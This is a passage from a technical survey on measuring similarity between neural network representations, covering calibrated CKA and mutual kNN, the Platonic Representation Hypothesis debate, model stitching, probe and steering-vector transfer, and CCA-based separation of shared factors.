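If the two representations are unrelated, the correct pairing is statistically equivalent to a random pairing, so the probability that its similarity exceeds the threshold is at most $\alpha$.

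If the observed CKA is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.80, the calibrated score is $(0.85 - 0.80)/(1 - 0.80) = 0.25$. With a threshold of 0.10, the same raw score would give 0.83. Two networks with identical representations score 1 with either threshold.

When the reported score is a maximum over layer pairs, step 3 has to include the search for that maximum. Each round applies the same shuffle to every layer of the second network, scores all layer pairs, and keeps only the largest score. Steps 4 to 6 then use these maxima. Sharing the shuffle preserves the resemblance between adjacent layers, so the test does not treat them as independent attempts. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum would not be enough, because about 51 of 1,024 unrelated pairs would exceed their own 5% thresholds.

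This test is easy to pass because its null hypothesis is that the two representations are unrelated. Two networks that both separate animals from buildings will pass it even if their representations have nothing else in common. The calibrated score is more informative than the p-value, but it has no natural unit, so a score of 0.25 does not mean that the networks share a quarter of their features.

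### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Chance levels became important in the debate over whether models of images and models of text are converging. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different training objectives, data and modalities are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name alludes to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which correspond here to images and captions.

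The first part of the hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues call the "Anna Karenina scenario", is that all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. This resembles statistical identifiability, extended from retrained copies of one model to different models. The second part is that this shared representation reflects the reality behind the data, which is closer to structural identifiability.

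"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports two comparisons, both using mutual kNN. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks on a standard benchmark agreed more with each other. The comparison between modalities used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, with the images given to vision models and the captions to language models. Each pair of models was scored by its best result over all layer pairs, with $k = 10$. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbour lists agreed with those of vision models. CLIP models, which learn from images and captions together, agreed with language models more than purely visual models did.

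Huh and colleagues argued that representations should be expected to converge. Fewer representations can support many tasks than one, so each new task removes some candidates, and larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best of those that remain. This argument requires near-optimal performance to rule out the other candidates, but the constructions of Nielsen and colleagues show that it does not always do so. Huh and colleagues also acknowledged that different senses may carry different information, which could limit convergence. For example, touch conveys shape but not colour.

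### Recalibrating the evidence

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 1,024 pairs, with 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. The ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the chance level of CKA could differ greatly between models. They correlated each measure with the language models' capability ranking, before and after calibrating the maximum over layers.

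| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After calibration, the trend in neighbour lists remained, but the trends in measures of overall geometry became much weaker. Kernel CKA with a small width, which compares distances between nearby inputs, showed no alignment. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models' representations are becoming more similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs are. They found the same pattern when comparing language models with video models.

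Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration may have removed the trend in CKA. The layers with the highest chance level mostly determine the threshold for a maximum, and they may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small model's best-matching layers score 0.30, with a chance level of 0.05, while another of its layers has a chance level of 0.15. In a larger model, the best-matching layers score 0.35, still with a chance level of 0.05, but the highest chance level is 0.28. The calibrated maximum falls from $(0.30 - 0.15)/0.85 = 0.18$ to $(0.35 - 0.28)/0.72 = 0.10$, but if the best-matching layers are calibrated against their own chance level, their score rises from 0.26 to 0.32.

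The test used four families of language models, paired with 17 vision models. For each family, the table gives the average rank correlation between model size and the maximum CKA.

| Family | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. It remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or end of each network, calibration didn't change the sign of the trend in any of the four families. Raw CKA maxima are therefore poor evidence for global convergence, but the recalibration doesn't rule it out.

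These trends are fragile, though. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Preprocessing also reversed the size trend at the middle layers of BLOOMZ. When Shi and colleagues clipped extreme activations, as Huh's group had done, the trend was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual kNN after subtracting the average shuffled score. Without clipping, the values were −1.00 and −0.92. Even the neighbour trend, which both hypotheses rely on, can therefore depend on a processing step that papers seldom discuss.

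### Neighbours, spanning trees and distances

Mutual kNN is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference matters. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these differences with a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two trees share.

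After calibration, both mutual kNN and tree overlap generally rose with model capacity. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length,

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\lvert \log D_X - \log D_Y \rvert}{t}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the normalised lengths and $t$ sets the tolerance. As they lowered $t$ from 1 to 0.0001, the scores fell and the trends flattened at both scales. They concluded that models converge on relations between inputs, locally and globally, but much less on distances.

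Under a strict setting such as $t = 0.01$, a link whose lengths differ by 1% keeps only 37% of its weight, and one whose lengths differ by 20% keeps almost none. Even two noisy copies of the same geometry would score poorly. The decline therefore shows that distances do not match precisely, but they could still be becoming more similar.

Agreement between spanning trees also mostly reflects local structure. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, provided all distances are different. In Shi and colleagues' vision–language pairs, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The remaining links agreed more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but their agreement showed no clear trend with model size. So there is some common structure beyond nearest neighbours, but little evidence that it grows with model size.

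Nonlinear differences in scale explain almost none of the discrepancy between pretrained networks' distances. Two models differ only in scale if they agree on the order of all distances, as if one measured in metres and the other in the logarithm of metres. Shi and colleagues prove that two contrastive learning objectives can produce exactly this difference in an idealised model. In the typical pair of pretrained networks, after the best linear conversion of one model's squared distances into the other's, allowing any increasing conversion removed about another 0.1% of the discrepancy or less.

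### Larger galleries

The gallery is the set of items searched for a query's nearest neighbours. In a gallery of only 1,024 items, a photograph of a car may have no other car nearby, and both models may pick the same bus because there is no closer match. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept Huh's 1,024 pairs as queries but searched for neighbours in galleries of up to 15 million image–caption pairs. Mutual kNN with $k = 10$ between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

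The score nevertheless rose relative to chance. At 1,024 items, it was about 14 times the chance level of 0.0098. At 15 million, chance is 0.0000007, so a score of 0.008 is roughly 12,000 times as high. A permutation test would reject the null hypothesis in both cases. But as Koepke and colleagues point out, identical representations would share all their neighbours in a gallery of any size. An overlap of 0.8% is far from that, even though it would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

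With $k$ fixed, the comparison becomes finer as the gallery grows. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, while ten out of 15 million are the closest 0.00007%. When $k$ was kept at 1% of the gallery, the score was stable. Similarly, in a gallery of a million, the trend with language-model strength vanished for $k = 10$ but returned for $k = n/100$. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two modalities share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. By this account, the "local" agreement that survived Gröger's calibration was also coarse, because ten neighbours in about a thousand are the closest 1%.

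Shi and colleagues agree that at least part of the fall comes from the change of scale. They measured how fast the score falls as the gallery grows from 256 to 16,384 photographs. Their fitted slopes imply that when the gallery becomes ten times larger, vision–language pairs keep about 27% of their score, pairs of vision models 62%, and pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their random seed 98%. A score due to chance alone would fall to 10%. A finer scale therefore need not lower the score when two models agree in detail. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs from the same modality kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the largest galleries. The steep fall for image–text pairs is good evidence that current models do not share fine structure across images and text, although it leaves open whether later ones will.

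Poor captions could be part of the explanation, since a model cannot represent details that its input omits. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models improved with longer captions but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that point, CKA was 83–92% of its value for pairs of vision models. RSA, which here compares the rank order of all distances, was only 51–58% of its value for those pairs. Missing detail in the captions therefore explains part of the gap, but apparently not most of it.

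Several photographs can share a good caption, and each can be captioned well in many ways. When Koepke and colleagues added several generated images per caption or several captions per image, mutual kNN fell, even though they counted any version of the right item as a match. An image's nearest neighbours may all be pictures with the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbours are captions of other pictures. In such data, a low score may reflect unequal density rather than disagreement between the representations, a limitation of the measure that Koepke and colleagues stress.

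### Newer models and cleaner captions

The hypothesis also predicts that alignment will keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues evaluated 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs and tested whether the line fitted to Huh's models predicts the alignment of newer ones. When they measured performance with tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted the newer models' alignment worse than the average of those models did ($R^2$ from −1.75 to −0.58). The line had some predictive value for two measures closer to text prediction ($R^2$ of 0.30 and 0.49).

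In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3, always using 1,024 pairs and $k = 10$. They found that the correlation between alignment and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, depends on the captions.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 | 0.25 |
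| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI, long and human-written | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, summarised to a tenth of the length | 0.59 | 0.005 |

The correlation for the full DOCCI captions was still 0.66 after calibration. The summaries preserved most of the trend, so Herbst and colleagues attribute it to the captions being clean and informative rather than to their length. Alignment did not correlate significantly with accuracy on school mathematics problems, which suggests that it is more closely related to knowledge about the visible world than to general ability.

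With 21 models, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.32 to 0.85, so the contrast with Wikipedia's 0.46 is suggestive at best. Several models also come from the same family and are not independent. The two findings are compatible, because a correlation across all models can be positive even if alignment has levelled off among the strongest. Koepke and colleagues tested for that levelling off. Both trend studies used 1,024 items, so Herbst's result supports continuing convergence only in coarse structure.

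### Possible reasons for convergence

In defense of the hypothesis, Bangachev and colleagues propose a mechanism in which every model encodes the same short list of attributes for each object but assigns them its own directions and strengths. If noise and overlap between directions are small, objects with many attributes in common end up close together in every model, though the overall geometry can differ. If this is right, models should agree more on things they have seen often, because they have learned them with less noise. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words and found higher agreement for the more frequent ones.

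They also suggest that CKA rises with width because a wider network has more room to keep the directions of different attributes apart, which brings its similarities closer to the true overlap in attributes. If so, the rise in raw CKA could be partly genuine. Shuffling breaks the link between inputs, so a genuine gain should survive calibration at a fixed pair of layers. The explanation should therefore be tested on the calibrated score for a fixed pair, not on the raw maximum.

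*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) presents an identifiability theorem. It assumes that two modalities depict the same world and that the training pairs for each model relate the same states of that world. The two training problems are then the same problem in different coordinates, so their solutions match up to a rotation. The theorem's premise is strong for photographs and captions, because each has factors the other lacks. The paper also reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned with vision better than language models 660 times as large. If so, the training objective may matter more than size.

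None of these measurements tests the second part of the hypothesis, that the common representation depicts reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why using a problem from the philosophy of mind. An internal state that responds to dogs also responds to the pattern of light that dogs reflect, and in bad light it may respond to horses. Correlation alone doesn't show which of these the state represents. Landau and Keren suggest studying how the rest of the network uses the state, which requires interventions as well as similarity scores.

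### A checklist for comparing representations

1. Sample size. Compute the participation ratio of both representations and use enough inputs to keep the chance level low. If both ratios are 200, a chance level for CKA below 0.05 takes more than 4,000 inputs. For CCA, the full number of dimensions counts. Report the raw score and the threshold along with the calibrated score.

2. Layer search. Choose the layers beforehand, or choose them on one set of inputs and score them on another. If the result is a maximum, repeat the whole search in every shuffle. Add the result for a fixed layer and for debiased CKA, since a trend that appears only in the calibrated maximum may come from the threshold.

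3. Dependent samples. The permutation test assumes that inputs are interchangeable, and Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped samples need restricted shuffles. Take 1,000 video frames from 100 clips, with nearly identical frames within each clip and a participation ratio of 20. Shuffling single frames suggests a chance level for CKA of $20/999 = 0.02$, but shuffling whole clips gives $20/99 = 0.20$. Mutual kNN with $k = 9$ would be close to 1 for almost any two networks, because each frame's neighbours are the other nine frames of its clip.

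4. Gallery density. State both $k$ and $n$, remove near-duplicates, and compare scores from different galleries only at the same $k/n$. Then repeat the measurement with a much smaller $k/n$ to see whether the agreement extends to details.

5. Same-modality ceiling. Score two good models of the same modality on the same inputs. Herbst and colleagues found a mutual kNN slightly above 0.3 between separately trained vision and language models on two sets of clean captions, compared with about 0.5 within a modality. CLIP's own image and text embeddings scored lower than the separately trained pair, so a score of 0.3 is high for a comparison between images and text, but well below what two models of the same modality achieve.

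## Fitting a map between two networks and testing it by function

To use one network's probe in another network, a researcher needs an explicit map that predicts the second network's activations for an input from the first network's. A similarity score does not provide this map, even when it is far above chance. The researcher can judge the map by its prediction error or by function, checking whether the second network or a transferred probe still works with the mapped activations.

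### Collecting matched activations

Both networks process the same inputs, and the researcher records one layer of each. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fixed a layer in the smaller of two language models and picked the layer of the larger one that had the highest average SVCCA correlation with it on a small sample. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used a layer chosen in advance, at about 44% of each model's depth.

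Language models from different families split text into different tokens, so the tenth token in one model may have no counterpart in the other. Sadeghi and Becker therefore record activations only at the last token of each text, where both models have processed the same text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses only words that are a single token in every model. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extends a window in each token sequence until all windows contain the same text, then pairs the activations at their last tokens.

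The next step is to subtract each network's mean activation and divide by its typical activation length, both computed from the fitting inputs alone. Suppose every activation is a fixed vector of length 10 plus a perpendicular, input-specific part of length 1. Without centring, a map that always predicts the fixed vector has a cosine of $10/\sqrt{101} = 0.995$ with the true activation. Networks also differ in scale. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker used, activations had a length of about 10 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

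Fitting the map, choosing settings such as the penalty on large weights in ridge regression, and testing each need separate inputs. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts (6,400 sentences, each used once in full and once cut in half) and chose the penalty on 3,200 others. Near-duplicates, such as the full and cut versions of a sentence, belong in the same split, or the test becomes too easy.

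A map that fits well on general text may fit worse on the texts a researcher cares about. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48–70% of the variance in the second model's activations on held-out neutral text, but only 13–47% on texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

### How easily each kind of map overfits

| Map | Free parameters at width 4,096 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 8,386,560 | distances and angles agree, up to overall scale |
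| Linear | 16,777,216 | the representations differ by stretching and shearing |
| Affine | 16,781,312 | the same, plus a shift |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer of 4,096 units | 33,562,624 | the second representation is some function of the first |

After centring, the linear and affine maps are practically the same. A nonlinear map can perform its own computations, so its success shows little more than that the first network's activations contain the necessary information.

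Each input gives 4,096 equations for the weights of a linear map, one for each coordinate of the second network. With 4,096 inputs, there are as many equations as weights, so a map fitted to that many inputs or fewer can generally match the data perfectly, even if the pairs are shuffled.

More inputs reduce the problem only slowly. If $n$ Gaussian activations of width $d$ are unrelated to their targets, an unpenalised linear map still explains about $d/n$ of the variance in the data used to fit it. On new data its $R^2$ is about $-d/(n-d-1)$, where a negative value means it predicts worse than the mean would.

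| Inputs, with $d = 4{,}096$ | $R^2$ on the fitting data | $R^2$ on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.82 | −4.5 |
| 12,800 | 0.32 | −0.47 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

Held-out data expose this kind of overfitting. A control fitted on shuffled pairs also shows what the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty and any functional test, achieves without any true correspondence. The researcher shuffles the pairs used for fitting and for choosing the penalty, but leaves the test pairs intact.

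Rotations have about half as many free parameters as general linear maps and an exact (Procrustes) solution, but they can overfit too. A few hundred random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so some rotation maps them close to any other such set, however the vectors are paired.

Murphy and Brostow found that maps restricted to rotations achieved 92% of the steering effect of ridge-penalised linear maps. They gave each word a vector in a hidden layer, pointing in the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They computed these vectors by averaging, over many texts, the derivative of the last layer with respect to the hidden one. They then fitted maps between language models on 6,000 words and used the mapped vectors of 300 other words to steer the second model.

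This suggests that the models differ mostly by a rotation, at least in the directions that promote words. But 6,000 words provide only about 1.5 equations per weight for a model of width 4,096. The linear map might improve with more words, so the 92% may overstate how well the rotation compares with it.

### Relative representations

A researcher can also compare networks without fitting a map. Moschella and co-authors (2023), as Koepke and colleagues note, describe each input by its similarities to a set of anchor inputs. If both networks process the same anchors, each represents an input as a list of cosines, and the lists have the same length and meaning even if the networks differ in width. A decoder trained on one network's lists then works directly on the other's. Only the anchors have to be paired.

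The input $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so its cosines with the anchors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are 0.6 and 0.8. The table shows what happens when a second network stores transformed versions of all three vectors.

| Transformation | Input | Anchors | Cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Rotation by 90° | (−4, 3) | (0, 1), (−1, 0) | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Everything times 10 | (30, 40) | (10, 0), (0, 10) | 0.60, 0.80 |
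| First axis times 3 | (9, 4) | (3, 0), (0, 1) | 0.91, 0.41 |
| Shift by (5, 0) | (8, 4) | (6, 0), (5, 1) | 0.89, 0.96 |

Relative representations remove the effects of rotation and uniform scaling, and centring also removes shifts. They don't remove the effect of a general linear map. In this example, stretching one axis changes which anchor is closest to the input. Whitening both networks' representations first would reduce a linear map to a rotation. The method therefore suits networks that differ mainly by rotations, and Murphy and Brostow credit Moschella's group, among others, with showing that many encoders do.

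### Stitching

Stitching tests a map by running the first network up to the chosen layer, applying the map, and feeding the result into the later layers of the second network. If $f_{\le i}$ stands for the first network up to layer $i$, $g_{>j}$ for the second network after layer $j$, and $T$ for the map, the stitched network is

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

Only the map $T$ is trainable. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) introduced the method for image classifiers and found, as Koepke and colleagues summarise it, that early layers are more interchangeable than late ones. Bansal and colleagues (2021) used it to compare networks with the same architecture but different seeds or training. Their map was a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every image position. They counted two networks as compatible at a layer if the stitched network roughly matched or exceeded the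 accuracy of the second network alone. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez et al., 2022) extended the comparison to layers of different shapes.

A researcher can train $T$ on the correct labels, on the second network's output probabilities, or on its activations at the stitching layer. Training on the activations, called direct matching, is the ordinary map fitting described above. Chen and colleagues used it for pairs of language models from the same family. They trained affine maps in both directions at once, with a penalty to make each map undo the other. The table gives the loss for predicting the next token, where lower is better.

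| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Small to large and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 |
| GPT-2 small, medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2 2B, 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 |

The GPT-2 stitch from small to medium performs about as well as the small model alone, so the extra capacity of the medium model's later layers does not help. The Gemma stitch from 2B to 9B performs worse than either model alone. Its loss is 0.76 higher than the 2B model's, which means it gives the correct token less than half the probability that the 2B model does, on (geometric) average. Yet the round trip has almost no effect on Gemma's performance. The map preserves the information the 2B model uses, but in a form that the 9B model's later layers cannot use well. A low round-trip error is therefore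 weak evidence that two models' representations are compatible.

### Moving probes, concept directions and labels

Probe weights and concept directions need different matrices, as the theory of identical predictions already implied. With separate maps fitted in each direction, $M_{A\to B}$ and $M_{B\to A}$, a concept direction $\delta$ from model A becomes $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$ in model B. A probe $w$ goes the other way round. Model B's activations first have to be translated into A's space, and since

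$$w \cdot (M_{B\to A}\, h_B) = (M_{B\to A}^\top w)\cdot h_B,$$

the probe's weights in B are $M_{B\to A}^\top w$. The maps' offsets only shift the probe's score by a constant, and they cancel out of a concept direction.

Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on all six ordered pairs of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, for truthfulness and sentiment. The probes were covariance-adjusted differences between the two classes' means, and the concept directions were the unadjusted differences. They compared each transferred vector with the second model's own. To keep the steering comparison fair, they set the strength of each intervention so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

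Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. For example, if the model's own probe has an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, a transferred probe that keeps 85% scores $0.5 + 0.85 \times 0.46 = 0.89$. Transferred concept directions kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the second model's own directions. This was a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 cases.

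Using the wrong rule can make a transfer fail. The truthfulness probe transferred from LLaMA to Gemma kept 89% with the correct matrix and 10% with the matrix for concept directions. Gemma's truthfulness direction had 62% of the full effect in LLaMA under the correct rule, but a small opposite effect under the probe rule. The two rules are the same for an orthogonal map. Such a map transferred probes about as well as the ridge maps in ten cases, but did clearly worse for sentiment probes transferred into Gemma (57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91%).

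The evidence that probes transfer better than concept directions is suggestive at most. The area under the ROC curve saturates near 1, which makes losses look small. The probes kept 65–79% of the distance between the classes, measured in standard deviations, and this share exceeded the steering ratio in nine of 12 cases. The maps also fit the concept texts poorly, so they may account for part of the steering losses. The 12 cases come from only three models, so they are far from independent.

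Within model families, Chen and colleagues found that probes trained on Pythia-70M were about as accurate on mapped activations from Pythia-160M as probes trained directly on Pythia-160M. Steering vectors transferred less reliably. Vectors that make Gemma-2 answer in another language tended to work either about as well as the receiving model's own vector or hardly at all, and those for more common languages transferred better.

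The same maps can transfer a whole sparse autoencoder. Each feature has a direction that detects it, which transfers like a probe, and a direction that writes it into the activations, which transfers like a concept direction. The features keep their numbers, so researchers could reuse their existing descriptions, though Chen and colleagues' results suggest checking these in the new model first. Features that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those tied to meaning transferred either well or badly. One feature that deactivates an attention head in GPT-2 small also deactivated one in GPT-2 medium, but it activated another head too. Although the transferred autoencoder reconstructed activations worse than one trained on the larger Pythia model, starting training from it cut the computation needed to explain about 90% of the variance by 30–50%.

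### Successful stitches between unrelated representations

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that a stitched network can work perfectly even when its two halves use entirely different information. They trained one classifier on plain patches of colour and another on greyscale handwritten digits. They then assigned each of ten colours to a digit and trained a stitch from the first network to the second. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, while the digit classifier reached 99.0% on its own task. By the usual criterion, the networks were compatible at every layer tested, although neither had been trained on the other's kind of data.

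They also replaced the first network's activations with clusters of random noise, one per class. The later layers of an ImageNet classifier sorted this noise into classes with 100% accuracy, compared with the classifier's 76.1% on real photographs. They then stitched a photograph classifier into a birdsong classifier. When joined at the last layer, the combined network labelled photographs from ten classes with 88.4% accuracy, above the birdsong classifier's 78.0% on its own task.

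Linear algebra explains how this can happen. If ten cluster centres are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any ten places, including those where the second network's ten classes lie. The labels determine which centre goes where. Smith and colleagues likewise attribute their results largely to well-separated clusters, and found that accuracy fell as they added noise around the centres. Stitching failed at some layers. For instance, the noise clusters reached only 4.8% accuracy before the first block of the ImageNet network. But a failure is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a better map.

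### Replies and controls

These results count most against stitches trained on labels. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that such stitches produce activations unlike any that the second network normally receives. They can also make other layers appear more similar to a given layer than that layer is to itself. The paper recommends matching activations directly, which produces normal activations when a match is possible. The language-model maps above were also trained on activations, using neutral text, so they could not have learned an arbitrary assignment from concept labels.

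Direct matching still cannot separate two cues that always occur together. If each digit in the data has its own colour, with every 0 red and every 1 green, the activations of a network that represents only colour predict the digit clusters in a network that recognises digits. Researchers can separate the cues by testing on images that combine colour and digit at random. A stitch from the colour network would then agree with the digit network about 10% of the time, while a stitch from another network that recognises digits would still work. This test is easy to run, but the researcher has to know which cues to separate.

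In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) propose a test that doesn't require this knowledge. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly like the original. They then fit the map on these synthetic images, using the second network's responses to them as targets, and test it on ordinary images. If the first network represents only colour, its synthetic images need not contain a digit, so the map learns nothing useful from the second network's responses to them. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that this test distinguishes networks trained on different cues where ordinary stitching does not. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks also looked less similar to ordinary ones under this test than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

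The method cannot work with correct labels as targets, because the synthetic images inherit the labels of the originals. It may also understate how similar two networks are, because they might use the same cues in photographs and still respond differently to synthetic images that look like noise.

Other controls test simpler explanations. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure how much the stitch itself learns. For steering, the natural comparison is a random direction with the same side effect on neutral text. When Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "unknown", abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points on questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently. Random directions raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points, so part of the effect came simply from disturbing the models.

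### One adequate map does not exclude others

A map that passes all these tests shows that at least one adequate map exists. Suppose the first network's two activations are always equal, $(t, t)$, and the second network's only activation is $t$. Linear maps with weights $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(5, -4)$ all predict the second network perfectly. For a new kind of input with activations $(1, 0)$, they predict 1, 0, 0.5 and 5. A small ridge penalty would favor $(0.5, 0.5)$ because it has the smallest sum of squared weights, but this preference comes from the penalty, not the data. Real activations also vary very little in some directions, and the data hardly constrain the map there.

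Functional tests leave even more freedom, because the second network's later layers may produce similar outputs from different activations. Sadeghi and Becker transferred sentiment directions from LLaMA and Qwen into Gemma. The transferred directions had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own direction, yet had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself with every label moved up by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. At later layers, the stitched network predicted the shifted labels as well as the unaltered network predicted the true ones. Several maps can therefore connect the same two halves, each successful on its own set of labels.

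A researcher can measure part of this freedom by refitting the map on different subsets of the inputs and with different penalties, then comparing the transferred directions. If the directions agree, the data determine the transferred direction between these two networks, within the chosen class of maps. If they differ but steer equally well, the evidence does not show that the networks share the concept's direction.

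## Separating shared from private factors in paired data with linear methods

A fitted map predicts one network's activations from another's, but it does not divide them into a part that both networks share and a part that only one of them has. To make that division, a researcher needs a model of how the activations arose. The simplest model treats each of $K$ paired datasets as a linear mixture of its own hidden sources:

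$$x^{[k]} = A^{[k]} s^{[k]}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

The datasets can come from different modalities, or from different networks that process the same inputs. The mixing matrices $A^{[k]}$ are unknown and need not resemble each other. Each source may depend on the sources with the same index in the other datasets, but it is independent of all sources with a different index. A source is private if it is independent of its counterparts in all the other datasets.

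### The subspace that CCA recovers

Because CCA ignores how much variance a projection has, it can find a very faint shared source. Let $c$ be shared and $p_1$ and $p_2$ private, all independent with unit variance, and let

$$x^{[1]} = (c + 10p_1,\ p_1), \qquad x^{[2]} = (c + 10p_2,\ p_2).$$

The shared source contributes less than 1% of the variance in each dataset. But subtracting ten times the second coordinate from the first leaves exactly $c$ in both datasets, so CCA recovers $c$ with a correlation of 1. SVCCA with its usual 99% threshold would first reduce each dataset to one principal component. That component is almost entirely private, so the resulting correlation would be about 0.01.

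Karakasis and Saad present a general theorem by Ibrahim and Sidiropoulos for data without noise. Suppose there are $D$ shared sources with the same values in both datasets, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ private ones. The first $D$ canonical pairs span exactly the shared sources if two conditions hold:

1. The lists of values that the $D + L_1 + L_2$ sources take over the inputs are linearly independent. This requires at least $D + L_1 + L_2$ inputs.
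2. Neither mixing matrix merges any of its own sources. Dataset $k$ therefore needs at least $D + L_k$ coordinates.

The second condition is stricter than necessary. A dataset can contain the sum of two private sources, rather than each one separately, as long as it keeps the shared sources.

If the first condition fails, private directions can appear shared. For example, centring 5,000 inputs leaves 4,999 dimensions, so two unrelated representations of width 4,096 must overlap in at least 3,193 dimensions, which gives at least 3,193 canonical correlations of exactly 1.

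The theorem also does not distinguish between interesting and uninteresting shared factors. If half the captioned photographs come from a website with dark pictures and terse captions, lighting and phrasing are correlated, and the website is a shared factor even if the researcher has no interest in it.

Noise weakens the result quickly when the shared source is weak. In the example above, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate lowers the top canonical correlation from 1 to 0.50, because the projection that isolates $c$ also multiplies the second coordinate's noise by ten.

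### What a correlation below 1 leaves open

Many shared factors appear in slightly different forms in the two datasets, like the exact hue in a photograph and the colour name in its caption. Karakasis and Saad contrast two definitions of what such datasets have in common. Under the strict definition, a variable is common only if one can compute it exactly from either dataset alone, so two Gaussian sources with a correlation of 0.9 have nothing in common. Under the generative definition, the common part is whatever explains the dependence between the datasets, and every nonzero canonical correlation counts.

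The generative definition raises a further ambiguity. Let a hidden cause $v$ influence both sources, with independent noise $n_1$ and $n_2$, all of unit variance:

$$s^{[1]} = \ell_1 v + \sqrt{1 - \ell_1^2}\; n_1, \qquad s^{[2]} = \ell_2 v + \sqrt{1 - \ell_2^2}\; n_2.$$

The correlation between the sources $s^{[1]}$ and $s^{[2]}$ is $\ell_1 \ell_2$. A correlation of about 0.9 fits loadings of 0.95 and 0.95, but also 0.99 and 0.91. So even if CCA recovers both sources perfectly, the data do not determine which dataset records the cause $v$ more faithfully. Below, recovering the sources means recovering $s^{[1]}$ and $s^{[2]}$, not $v$.

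### Two Gaussian sources in two datasets

No method can unmix two independent Gaussian sources from a single dataset of independent samples, as the example $(2z_1,\ z_1 + z_2)$ showed at the start. A second dataset can change this. Let the sources be $s_1, s_2$ in the first dataset and $t_1, t_2$ in the second, all Gaussian with unit variance, and let the observed data be

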